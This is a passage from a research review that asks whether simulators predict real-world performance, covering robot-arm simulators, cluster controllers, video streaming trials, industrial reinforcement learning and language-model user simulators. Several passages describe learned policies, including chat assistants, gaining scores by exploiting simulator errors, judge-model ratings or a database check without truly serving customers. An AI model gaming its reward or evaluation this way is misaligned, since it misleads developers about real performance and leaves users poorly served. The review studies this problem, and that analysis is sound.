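Later studies mostly concern robot arms that grasp and move objects. Li and colleagues built a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER. They matched the simulated arm's movements to recordings of the real arm and placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. They tested six policies for one robot on three tasks, in a project that included about 1,500 test episodes overall. The correlation between simulated and real performance within a task averaged 0.92, with an MMRV of 0.056. Ranking the policies by their prediction error on held-out recordings, a common shortcut, gave a correlation of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375. The six included one policy from the very start of training and another from 15% of the way through, so some of the differences in quality were large and therefore easier to detect.

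SIMPLER also correctly predicted which of two policies would lose more performance when the real arm's appearance changed. In simulation, Octo-Base never succeeded with the original arm colours but succeeded in 29% of trials with colours closer to the real arm's. RT-1-X was less sensitive to the colours. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again fell more than RT-1-X's.

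SIMPLER predicted real performance less well for newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, on nine tasks in three simulators. Across 1,115 real trials and 11,800 simulated ones, the average correlations between simulated and real results were 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. These results don't contradict the original SIMPLER study, which used different tasks and a different robot, but they show that a simulator that predicts well in one setting may not do so in another. The correlation also depended on what the researchers changed in the tests. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real trials when the instructions were reworded, but its rank correlation was zero when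 the lighting and other visual features changed. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the real results, because each policy had about 45 real trials per type of change, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points for a success rate near 50%.

Other recent studies report higher correlations. *WorldComposer* (2026), *DREAM* (2026) and *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) use simulated scenes modelled on real ones. *PlayWorld* (2026), *RoboWorld* (2026) and *WoVR+* (2026) use learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict the next camera images from the robot's actions. The correlation for *RoboWorld* comes from a review, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026).

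| Study | Comparison | Agreement with reality |
|---|---|---|
| *WorldComposer* | Four policies, three tasks, several levels of difficulty | Pearson 0.91 |
| *DREAM* | Three policies, two tasks | Pearson 0.98 and 0.99, MMRV 0 |
| *YUBI-Real2Sim* | Two policies, nine combinations of scene and task | Right order in eight of nine |
| *PlayWorld* | 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy | Pearson 0.88 |
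| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies, against a leaderboard from real robots | Pearson 0.989 |
| *WoVR+* | Two policies on each of three tasks, 720 real trials | Pearson 0.97, rank 0.94 |

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) also found strong correlations between scores in simulation and in reality. They tested four types of policy at several stages of training, on four tasks with 20 starting arrangements each. On three of the tasks, scores in simulation were slightly higher than in reality.

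Several of these correlations rest on few policies. With only three policies, unrelated scores would produce a correlation above 0.98 about 6% of the time and rank the policies correctly one time in six. The figures from *WorldComposer* and *WoVR+* also pool results across tasks or levels of difficulty, so part of the agreement may reflect which tasks are hard. *X2Real* (2026) is an extreme case because it evaluates one policy across many tasks. Its correlation therefore measures how well the simulator predicts task difficulty and cannot show whether the simulator would pick the better of two policies. That correlation was 0.96 for general tasks but 0.74 once precision tasks were included.

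A simulator that usually ranks policies correctly can still be far off on the size of an advantage. In *DREAM*, simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, they were off by 31 points on average. In the one comparison where its simulation got the order wrong, the first policy succeeded in 40% of real trials and 38% of simulated ones, while the second succeeded in 35% and 74%. This would be a mild error under MMRV because the policies' real success rates are only 5 points apart. But someone who switched to the second policy because of the simulation would have expected to gain 36 points and would have lost 5.

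Learned simulators tend to show failed attempts as successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared several of them with a physics simulator, which stood in for reality, and found that the older ones often showed a task being completed after the robot had missed its grasp. In the line fitted to their results, a true success rate of 10% corresponds to a simulated rate of 18%, and a true rate of 80% to 82%. This inflates the scores of weak policies most and shrinks the measured difference between weak and strong ones.

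### Correcting a simulated score with a few real trials

A high correlation describes how a simulator did on other policies. A team assessing one policy can instead measure the simulator's error on that policy. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called SureSim, which uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining many predictions with a few true measurements.

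The team runs the policy in $n$ situations both on the real robot, with outcomes $Y_i$, and in simulation, with outcomes $f_i$. It also runs $N$ further situations in simulation only. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the estimate of real performance is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of 5,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds in 62% of the real ones and 78% of the simulated ones. The simulated success rate in the paired trials is 0.16 too high, so the corrected estimate of the real success rate is $0.80 + (0.62 - 0.78) = 0.64$. If the team draws all the situations at random from those in which it will use the policy, this estimate is right on average, however biased the simulator is.

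Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f}{n},$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of real and simulated outcomes. The correlation $\rho$ compares single trials of one policy, so it is high if the policy fails in simulation in the same situations where it fails in reality. More simulation shrinks only the first term. Using the real trials alone would give a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$, so even unlimited simulation saves no real trials unless

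$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_f}{2\sigma_Y}.$$

In the example, this threshold is 0.43. Real trials alone have a standard error of 0.069, and the value of adding simulation depends on how many of the 50 pairs end differently in simulation and reality:

| Pairs with different outcomes | Standard error of the corrected estimate | Real trials that would be as precise on their own |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.052 | 87 |
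| 12 | 0.066 | 55 |
| 14 | 0.072 | 46 |
| 22 | 0.091 | 28 |

Eight is the smallest number possible with these success rates, and 22 is about what unrelated outcomes would produce. In that case, the estimate is much worse with the simulation than without it.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm with about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, the correlation between paired real and simulated outcomes was 0.72, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by over 25%. For a more general policy started from four positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When the researchers dropped the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation no longer reduced the number of real trials needed, because the simulator had mainly predicted that this position was harder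 than the others.

The same formula works for an advantage if the team runs both policies in every situation and sets $Y_i$ and $f_i$ to the differences between their scores. It remains valid for a policy that exploits the simulator, because the real trials measure the resulting error. However, the team must choose the policy before running those trials, because using them to pick the best of many candidates will again make the winner's estimate too high. Many projects have no such trials. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, most results for AI agents that write code to control robots come from simulation alone, and the review recommends that reports state how many paired real trials exist, if any.

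### Policies optimized in the simulator that scores them

Li and colleagues tested policies trained on recordings of real robots, as did Wang, Syed and colleagues in their correlation study. Nobody had selected those policies for their simulated scores, so the sample was not biased toward policies that the simulator overrated. The same correlation may not hold for a policy that an algorithm has optimized in the simulator.

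Even without any exploitation, a search compares policies that are much more alike. Suppose the real success rates of a varied set of policies have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the simulator's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation is then

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{20^2+5^2}} = 0.97.$$

Suppose a team refines one good policy into many variants whose real success rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points. With the same errors, the correlation between simulated and real success rates among the variants is $2/\sqrt{2^2+5^2} = 0.37$. Most of the best variant's simulated lead would then be error, as in the earlier search over 100 policies. A simulator that is excellent for telling good policies from bad ones can therefore be nearly useless for finding the last few points of improvement. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) similarly warns that, for robot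 arms, even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn a rising simulated score into real improvement.

Reinforcement learning in a simulator adds the risk that a policy will score well because of the simulator's errors. *WoVR* (2026) describes how a learned simulator's errors build up over a run and how a policy trained inside it can exploit them. The clearest measured case is robot sliding in Habitat. All nine policies had trained in that simulator, and it overstated performance most for those that had trained with sliding.

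Training in simulation often produces gains in reality. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real legged robots without further training. The policies' designers vary the simulated physics and simulate the motors with models learned from data. Tasks that depend on contact, soft materials or vision usually need some real data as well.

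*WoVR+*, the successor to *WoVR*, provides a more direct test with robot arms. The researchers measured the correlation of 0.97 before any reinforcement learning, then trained one policy on six tasks inside a simulator learned from 120 real runs per task. Over 20 real trials per task, average success rose from 39.2% to 55.8%, and success improved on every task. The 95% confidence interval for the overall gain is about 4 to 29 points, so the policy almost certainly improved. But this gain does not show that the simulator predicted it accurately, or that further training would have kept helping.

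The training method mattered too. On a longer task, packing a phone into a box, the starting policy succeeded in 6 of 20 real trials. Five methods of training it in the learned simulator produced policies that succeeded in 4, 10, 10, 11 and 15 trials. The best and worst methods both started practice runs from recorded states partway through the task and differed mainly in how often they practised each stage.

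Training policies on simulated data can also change how well a simulator predicts their real performance. *PolaRiS* (2025) found that realistic copies of real scenes reliably gave high correlations only after the policies were briefly trained on a few hundred simulated demonstrations. In the comparison of three simulators, similar training raised REALM's average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, REALM was worse than with none at identifying which changes in conditions harm a policy most, probably because the policies had begun to overfit to the simulator. Both studies trained policies to imitate demonstrations, not to maximize a score, so they provide little evidence of how much reinforcement learning would distort the comparison.

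*PrimeSim* (2026) treats ranking fixed policies and training new ones as separate tests of a simulator, although its reference is another simulator rather than a real system. A team that trains in simulation could check whether training gains carry over to the real system by saving policies at regular intervals and running a few of them there. If real performance levels off or falls while the simulated score keeps rising, the later simulated gains are not evidence of real improvement, even if simulated and real scores were correlated across other policies.

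## How have simulated gains fared against stronger baselines and in field trials?

Outside robotics, few researchers have tested the same policies in matched simulated and real conditions. Some have instead repeated published simulations with a stronger baseline, and a few companies have measured their learned policies' gains in live use.

### Three cluster controllers, tested again

Software in a data centre continually decides how many copies of a service to run, which machines to put them on, and which jobs to start next. Researchers have spent over a decade developing learned policies for these decisions, but operators still rely mainly on hand-tuned rules. The usual explanation is that the performance of learned policies drops more than that of simple rules when measurements arrive late or the workload changes. In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey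 and Dustdar (2026) tested this explanation in simulation on three influential controllers. DeepRM allocates computing resources to jobs, and Decima schedules jobs that consist of dependent steps. A controller by Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini adds and removes copies of a service as demand changes.

Before running any test under disturbed conditions, the three researchers preregistered its comparator, cost measure, disturbance size, predicted direction, statistical test and rejection rule in a frozen, timestamped document. This stops a team from choosing the comparator or disturbance after seeing which gives the more striking result. They tested each of three controllers with late measurements, a workload with more very long jobs, and small input changes designed to mislead it. For each of the nine combinations of controller and disturbance, they predicted that the learned policy would do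 worse than the strongest simple comparator that came with its software. They ran both policies on the same 30 workloads and corrected for the number of tests.

Seven of the nine predictions failed. These failures are little evidence of how the learned policies would perform against the rules that operators use, though they seem favorable to learning. In the other two predictions, both about the Rossi controller, the comparator was already ahead before any disturbance.

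The clearest example is the Rossi controller under a ten-second delay. The first baseline was a simple threshold rule, which reacted to the outdated measurements by swinging between the smallest and largest number of copies allowed. The learned policy's cost was 965 units lower. The researchers then replaced the threshold rule with a copy of the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, the most widely used software for running such clusters. This autoscaler ignores deviations within 10% of its target and waits five minutes before removing copies, so it does not swing. With the policy, workloads and delay unchanged, the learned policy's advantage fell to 23 units.

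| Condition | Advantage over the threshold rule | Advantage over the production-style autoscaler |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −86 | −32 |
| Measurements ten seconds late | +965 | +23 |
| More very long jobs | −106 | −52 |
| Misleading inputs | −91 | −37 |

The autoscaler is a stronger baseline than the threshold rule only under delay. In the other three conditions, the threshold rule's cost was about 54 units lower. A baseline can therefore perform well in ordinary conditions but very badly in the one condition that a paper highlights.

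An operator would also tune the autoscaler. Khilji and colleagues tried eight combinations of its target load and waiting time. Under delay, the learned policy lost to the autoscaler in five of the eight, and its advantage in the others never exceeded 62 units.

The result also depends on whether the learned policy keeps learning during the test. The Rossi controller learns while it runs. When the researchers stopped it from learning, its cost without disturbances rose from 204 to 609 units. Under delay, it lost by 234 units to the threshold rule, which the learning version had beaten by 965.

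Decima's best-known result is a 21% improvement over tuned scheduling rules on a real cluster of 25 machines. Its developers released only a simulator and two simple comparators, so nobody can check that figure with the released software. Khilji and colleagues trained Decima for the full published budget and found that it finished jobs 3.0% sooner than the better of these comparators, which divides the machines into fixed shares. This does not refute the 21%, because the two figures come from different systems and comparators.

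Some results favoured learning. DeepRM's advantage without disturbances was reproducible. Jobs were slowed by an average factor of 36.5 under DeepRM and 61.0 under a well-known packing rule. DeepRM also stayed ahead at every realistic level of delay and of misleading input. The size of its lead under delay is less reliable, because the test handled outdated decisions in a way that left the packing rule doing nothing in 69% of steps. A more sensible method cut the lead by 63%.

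Decima beat both its supplied comparator and a scheduler that favours the job with the least work remaining, which the researchers added as a stronger test. By the paper's figures, though, the added scheduler was the weaker of the two comparators whenever conditions were disturbed. With misleading inputs, for example, Decima's average completion time was about 150,000 units shorter than the added scheduler's but only 2,000 units shorter than the supplied comparator's. When delay was introduced, Decima won all 30 paired runs at the preregistered delay but lost 24 of 30 at a quarter of that delay.

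### Does a comparison need an accurate simulator?

The simulators in these tests leave out contention for shared hardware, sudden bursts of traffic and rare slow responses. Khilji and colleagues accept that these omissions would undermine claims about absolute performance, but argue that a comparison of two policies on the same workload "holds whatever that trajectory omits".

This is correct for their main finding, that changing the comparator removes most of a simulated advantage. That finding is about the published evidence, which a better simulator would not change. The argument fails if someone uses the comparison to predict which policy would perform better in production, because the simulator's errors on the two policies cancel only if they are equal.

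In the paper's records of runs without disturbances, the learned Rossi controller changed the number or size of its copies about 1,500 times in each test period, while the threshold rule did so 56 times. The published cost function gives these changes a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.90 for failures to meet the promised level of service. If each change has a real cost that the simulator omits, the simulation underestimates the learned policy's total cost by about 27 times as much as the threshold rule's.

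Khilji and colleagues tested part of this by raising the weight on changes. At a weight of 0.30, the threshold rule's lead without disturbances grew about fivefold, but no weight they tried changed the winner in any comparison. A lead as small as 23 units would be easier to overturn. If the learned policy made 1,400 more changes than the production-style autoscaler, an omitted penalty of about 0.016 units per change would erase that lead.

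### A randomised trial in video streaming

A 2019 trial with real viewers showed that policies can rank differently on an artificial network than on the internet, even when all of them face identical conditions on the artificial one. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) reported early results from Puffer, the streaming service that later supplied the test data for CausalSim. Puffer offered six free television channels. It randomly assigned each visit to one of several algorithms for choosing picture quality, and viewers did not know which one they had. The main experiment ran for about seven months and covered 458,801 streams, or 8.5 years of video, split among five algorithms.

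One of them was Pensieve, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Its developers had reported gains of 12–25% over earlier methods. Another was buffer-based control (BBA), a simple rule that chooses video quality based on how many seconds the player has buffered.

| Algorithm | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Plans ahead, using a predictor trained on Puffer's own records | 0.12% | 16.9 dB |
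| MPC-HM | Plans ahead, using an average of recent speeds | 0.25% | 16.8 dB |
| BBA | Follows the reserve of video | 0.19% | 16.8 dB |
| Pensieve | Uses a neural network trained in simulation | 0.17% | 16.5 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | Plans ahead more cautiously, using the same average | 0.10% | 16.2 dB |

Pensieve delivered lower picture quality than BBA, and the difference in stalling could have been due to chance. On slow connections, Pensieve stalled less, but its picture quality was still clearly lower.

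Pensieve's goal and inputs, as well as its simulator, could have affected its result in this trial. Pensieve maximises the amount of data per second of video, while the trial measured picture quality, and the other four algorithms had data on the quality of every version of the video they could send. Yan and colleagues had asked Pensieve's developers for advice, trained six Pensieve models and picked the best, but they could not easily change its goal. They also cite a large test at Facebook, where a similar policy raised the data rate by 1.6% over 30 million streams and had no detectable effect on stalling.

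Fugu provides a cleaner test. It combines a conventional planning algorithm with a neural network that predicts how long each piece of video will take to arrive. The researchers trained one version on Puffer's records and another in an emulator, which runs the real streaming software over an artificial network. The emulated links had a fixed 40-millisecond delay, and their capacity followed recordings from American broadband connections. The researchers described the emulator-trained version's performance on Puffer as "horrible" compared with every other algorithm. Both versions had the same planner and goal, so the training data are the likely cause.

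The emulator also ranked the other algorithms differently from real use. In the emulator, Pensieve stalled least and MPC-HM had the best picture quality, while most of the others traded picture quality against stalling. In the main experiment, RobustMPC-HM stalled least, and BBA stalled less than MPC-HM with no detectable loss of quality. Every algorithm in the emulator ran over the same recordings, the arrangement that Khilji and colleagues rely on. The emulator replayed the links' capacity, not the speeds that an older algorithm had achieved, so the bias that CausalSim corrects is probably not the main reason for the different rankings. Yan and colleagues suspect that the recordings lack the variability and rare extremes of real connections.

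Puffer also showed how much data a field trial can need. Only 3% of streams stalled, so a few bad connections could change an algorithm's average. Even with 1.75 years of video per algorithm, the 95% confidence interval for stalling extended 10–17% either side of the estimate. Detecting a true difference of 15% between two algorithms would take about two years of video. Earlier papers had reported gains of about that size from recordings or from real tests that lasted hours or days.

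The same noise limits Puffer's evidence about drift. In August 2019, the researchers compared a predictor retrained every day with versions trained between February and May, and found no significant difference. But each version had only 106 to 131 days of video, which would make the confidence intervals more than twice as wide as in the main experiment, so the comparison could have missed a moderate loss from outdated training.

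### Simulated gains that survived

Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023) improved the rule Meta uses to bid for advertising space on behalf of advertisers (*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*). The rule is a formula with about two dozen adjustable numbers. In Meta's simulator, reinforcement learning found values that beat the existing ones by more than 0.5%. The researchers then trained a separate policy on records of about 200,000 real campaigns and deployed only the new values. In two randomised tests, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion advertisements shown, performance rose by 0.17% and 0.16%.

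Both tests confirm a real improvement, but the simulated and deployed policies were different, so the results do not show that any one policy lost two thirds of its gain when deployed. Korenkevych and colleagues used the simulator to choose settings for the learning algorithm and to decide how long to train, which is close to Jiang's idea of a sandbox for testing a procedure.

*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) compares simulated and real results for the same policies at YouTube Music. New users choose favourite artists from a scrolling list, and a policy decides which artists to show next. The simulated users were neural networks trained on earlier sessions. The researchers connected them to the service's production software, so the simulator included that software's rules and limits.

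They first tested a policy that favours artists whom the user is likely to select:

| Test | Users | Change in artists selected | Change in artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| Live trial | 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

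The simulation's estimate of the change in selections was closer than the live trial's to the change measured after launch. But all three intervals for selections include zero, so the close match may be due to chance. The fall in the number of artists shown is better evidence, because both the simulated interval and the one after launch exclude zero. The results after launch come from a comparison over time, so they are reliable only if users' behaviour did not change for other reasons.

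In a second test, Hsu and colleagues simulated three new versions of the policy and chose the best, which had a simulated gain of 1.15% in the rate at which users select the artists they see. In a live trial, the gain was 2.06%, with an interval that excluded zero.

The third test shows how picking the best simulated result can overstate a gain. The researchers simulated nine values of one setting. The best had a simulated gain of 2.35% in selections, but a large live trial measured 0.79%. The estimated gains for two other values changed much less between simulation and the live trial, from 0.84% to 0.75% and from 0.07% to −0.12%. The simulated results had a margin of error of about 3.3 points. If nine policies were all only as good as the baseline and had independent errors of that size, the best would appear to gain about 2.5% by chance. The winner's simulated lead was therefore no evidence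 of an improvement, though the live results are also too noisy to show that there was none.

Hsu and colleagues expect the simulator to be useful when its training data include varied behaviour and the new policy does not differ radically from earlier ones. These policies were not trained by reinforcement learning against the simulated users, so they had little opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors.

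### Other industrial results

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) includes a further field result, from video compression. MuZero-RC decides how strongly to compress each frame. On 3,062 test clips it needed 6.28% fewer bits than the standard method for the same quality, and on part of YouTube's live traffic it saved about 4%. A team can test such a policy by running the actual compression program on stored videos, which leaves little room for simulation error. The smaller saving on live traffic may come from a different mix of videos.

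Alibaba trained a bidding policy in a simulator that replayed complete logs of past auctions. In a live test on ten advertisers who did not compete for the same keywords, the policy raised purchases per unit of spending by 35%. Among a thousand competing advertisers, it gained 6%. Rawat attributes the difference to competition between the learned bidders, which the policy did not account for. A policy that was also rewarded for the advertisers' combined purchases gained 13%. Like a simulator, a small live test can therefore omit an important mechanism, in this case competition between learned bidders.

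Alibaba's inventory policy, DeepStock, also achieved larger gains in its pilot than in its full rollout. On a hand-picked tenth of international products, it cut the time goods spent in stock by 9.5 days and the share of days without stock by 0.83 percentage points. When Alibaba extended it to all products, time in stock fell by one day for international goods and two for domestic ones, with no change in stock-outs. Alibaba calculated the rollout gains by comparing DeepStock's real results with a simulation of the old policy. If the simulation overstated the old policy's time in stock by a day, that error would account for the whole gain on international goods.

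The table lists these cases with others from Rawat's survey and the streaming trials. A dash means the source does not report that figure.

| System | Simulated or offline gain | Real gain | Comparator | Field evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, advertising bids | Over 0.5% (separately trained policy) | 0.17% and 0.16% | Existing bidding rule | Two randomised tests |
| YouTube Music, first policy | 1.36% more selections | −0.76% in the trial, 1.17% after launch | Policy then in use | Live trial, then before and after launch |
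| YouTube Music, later version | 1.15% higher selection rate | 2.06% | First policy | Live trial |
| MuZero-RC, video compression | 6.28% fewer bits | About 4% | Standard compression method | Part of live traffic |
| Pensieve on Puffer | 12–25% over earlier methods | Worse pictures, similar stalling | Buffer-based control | Randomised trial |
| Pensieve-like policy, Facebook | – | 1.6% higher data rate | Default algorithm | Large live test |
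| Alibaba, advertising bids | – | 13% more purchases per unit of spending | Keyword bidding | Live test, 1,000 advertisers |
| DeepStock, inventory | – | 1 to 2 days less in stock | Simulation of the old policy | Full rollout |
| DiDi, matching drivers to riders | – | 1.3% more driver income | Existing matching system | Alternating three-hour periods, five cities |
| YouTube, video recommendations | – | 0.85% more watch time | Previous version | Live test |
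| Cooling of two buildings | – | 9% and 13% less energy | Tuned conventional controllers | Alternating days |

The cooling results come from Luo and colleagues, who had no simulated gain to check. They compared days with similar weather and load, and discarded data from the two hours after each change of controller. Rawat does not count Google's better-known work on cooling its data centres as a confirmed case, because no public primary source shows that reinforcement learning controlled the plant.

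According to Rawat, live gains are typically 1% or 2%, while studies based only on simulation or historical data report gains from tens of percent to over 100%. These studies cover different problems, so the difference does not measure how much of a simulated gain is lost in deployment. Part of the difference is probably because live tests compare new policies with existing systems that companies have often tuned for years.

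### Failures that nobody publishes

A company that tests a policy and finds no gain has little reason to publish the result. Suppose companies test 100 learned policies, of which 20 bring a real improvement. Their trials detect 80% of the real improvements and wrongly show an improvement for 2.5% of the other policies. If the companies publish only positive results, readers will see 16 real successes, 2 false ones and no failures, although 80 of the 100 policies brought no improvement.

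Publication can also exaggerate gains. When a company launches only policies that pass a noisy trial, the trial results of the launched policies are too high on average, for the same reason the best simulated score is. Meta's second test helps here because it took place after the launch, with the old rule as the alternative. Luck in the first test could have contributed to the launch, but it could not have raised the second result, which was almost the same.

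Papers on newer systems sometimes report that earlier learned policies failed in deployment, though such reports don't show how often this happens. For example, in their paper on *Mowgli*, a system that sets the data rate of video calls, Agarwal, Pan and colleagues (2024) report that earlier researchers trained policies for this task in simulators or emulators and found that they performed poorly in production.

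### What the successes share

In most of the successful cases, the learned part is narrow. At Meta, it adjusts the numbers in an existing formula. At DiDi, it estimates how valuable a driver will be in each place, and a conventional algorithm still matches drivers to riders. A narrow policy has fewer ways to exploit a simulator, and the system stays closer to situations that its operators have already observed. But narrowness alone is not enough, because the emulator-trained version of Fugu did not work even though it had the same narrow predictor and conventional planner as the version that did.

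Many successful policies were trained on records of the real system. These records reflect mechanisms that a simulator might omit, but they cover only what the old policy tried. That limit mattered less for Mowgli, which was trained on records of Google Congestion Control (GCC). GCC is a widely used rule that usually changes the data rate in the right direction but too late, so the records already contained the right actions. Agarwal and colleagues found that rearranging those actions would raise the data rate by 19% and cut freezes by 80%. Across emulated and real networks, Mowgli achieved data rates 15–39% higher than GCC's.

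When records lack the necessary variety, a company has to create it, at some loss of performance. Meta added random variation to its bids for two weeks on a small share of traffic, which lowered performance there by about 0.5%. That loss was three times the eventual gain in percentage terms, but the gain applied far more widely. Learning directly from live use can reduce performance much more. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a video-call policy this way on their test network, 62% of calls had a lower data rate than under GCC.

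Keeping the old controller as a fallback limits such losses. The cooling system of Luo and colleagues returned control to the old controller whenever it predicted that no available action would be safe. This makes a trial less risky but does not improve the new policy.

Rawat's survey covers mostly successes, so it cannot show how often narrow policies trained on real records fail. Some policies trained in simulation also succeeded, including Alibaba's bidding policy, whose simulator replayed real auctions. The Fugu experiment gives better evidence about cause because the researchers changed the source of the training data and kept the design the same. On real connections, the version trained on Puffer's records was the only algorithm to beat BBA on both stalling and picture quality, while the version trained in the emulator did worse than all the others.

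## Do the same tests work when a language model plays the user?

Companies also use simulators to train and test chatbots and customer-service agents, because trials with real people are slow and a bad assistant can annoy customers. The simulator is usually a second language model that plays the user. The policy is the assistant, which reads the conversation so far and chooses what to write or which software tool to use. The tools and the customer database can run just as they would in deployment, so only the user needs to be simulated.

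*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the user as the environment's transition function, which determines the next state from the current state and the assistant's action. In many projects a language model also rates the finished conversation, so the reward is simulated too. An assistant can then exploit errors in the simulated user's replies and in the ratings.

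### 451 people and 31 simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with real people. τ-bench is a well-known test in which an agent handles airline and shop requests under a company's rules. The researchers paid 451 participants to play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and ran the same tasks with 31 language models in that role. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

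The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Simulated customers tended to give full details early, stay polite and work around the agent's mistakes. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave only a name and postcode when asked, did not know which order it was, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer in the same task, finished in three. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's.

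This inflation might cancel out in a comparison of two agents, but Zhou and colleagues ran the human trials with only one agent, so their results cannot show whether it does. Cooperative simulated customers could distort the advantage. Suppose, for example, that 10% of simulated customers leave out a necessary detail, but 50% of real ones do.

| Agent | Success when the request is complete | Success when a detail is missing | Simulated success | Real success |
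|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present agent | 80% | 40% | 76.0% | 60.0% |
| Asks better questions | 78% | 65% | 76.7% | 71.5% |
| Acts sooner | 84% | 30% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

The hasty agent ranks first in the simulator, although it would perform worst with real customers. An agent trained in this simulator would also have little reason to learn to ask for missing details.

### What the index measures

Zhou and colleagues summarise each simulator in a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour. If a feature occurs at rate $M$ in the simulator and $H$ among people, its score is

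$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives GPT-4o a score of 48. The fifth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent agree with people's ratings. For the sixth, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and average the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0, while comparing the groups of participants with each other gave 92.7.

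| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How much information each message gives | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Agent's success rates | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Most of these components concern whether the simulated customer resembles a person, while the last concerns operational validity for the output that developers usually report. A simulator can do well on one and poorly on the other. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for style, but its success rates were off by 9.6 points on average, slightly less than DeepSeek's 11.9 and close to the 8.1 between groups of people. A team that only wants to forecast this agent's success rate might reasonably prefer GPT-4o, whose index is 71.2.

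τ-bench counts a conversation as successful if the final database matches the expected one, but participants judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants may sometimes have been wrong, since a customer can't see whether a refund went through. Still, a policy trained on the database check could gain a real advantage by that measure without pleasing customers. Replacing the check with a language model's opinion would introduce another error, because GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale.

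The participants were also acting, and most were English-speaking Americans. People with a real refund at stake may be less patient, which would make the true gap larger.

### Believable conversations in the wrong proportions

A reader who checks face validity one simulated conversation at a time may find nothing wrong, because a polite customer who states everything at once is believable. The fault is that nearly all the simulated customers are like this, which the reader would notice only by comparing many conversations.

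*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares the proportions directly. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, such as how fully they specified requests and how they gave feedback. An algorithm sorts the descriptions into 500 groups, and the researchers measure how differently real and simulated users are distributed across them. On coding tasks, the best of 24 simulators had a divergence of about 0.25, where zero means identical proportions, compared with 0.03 between two sets of real users with similar goals. When the researchers compared the raw text instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users, because the conversations shared topics and vocabulary.

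Telling a simulated user to behave more like a person doesn't reliably make its forecasts more accurate. In a small trial of 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and express uncertainty. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people, but the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people. A reader would probably welcome the changes, but the average error in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

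### Training against one user and meeting another

Suh and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an advantage gained with simulated users survives with real people. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. One was a language model told to role-play a person with a given goal, which is the usual method. Another was the same model after further training on people's messages in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Two other language models scored the conversations.

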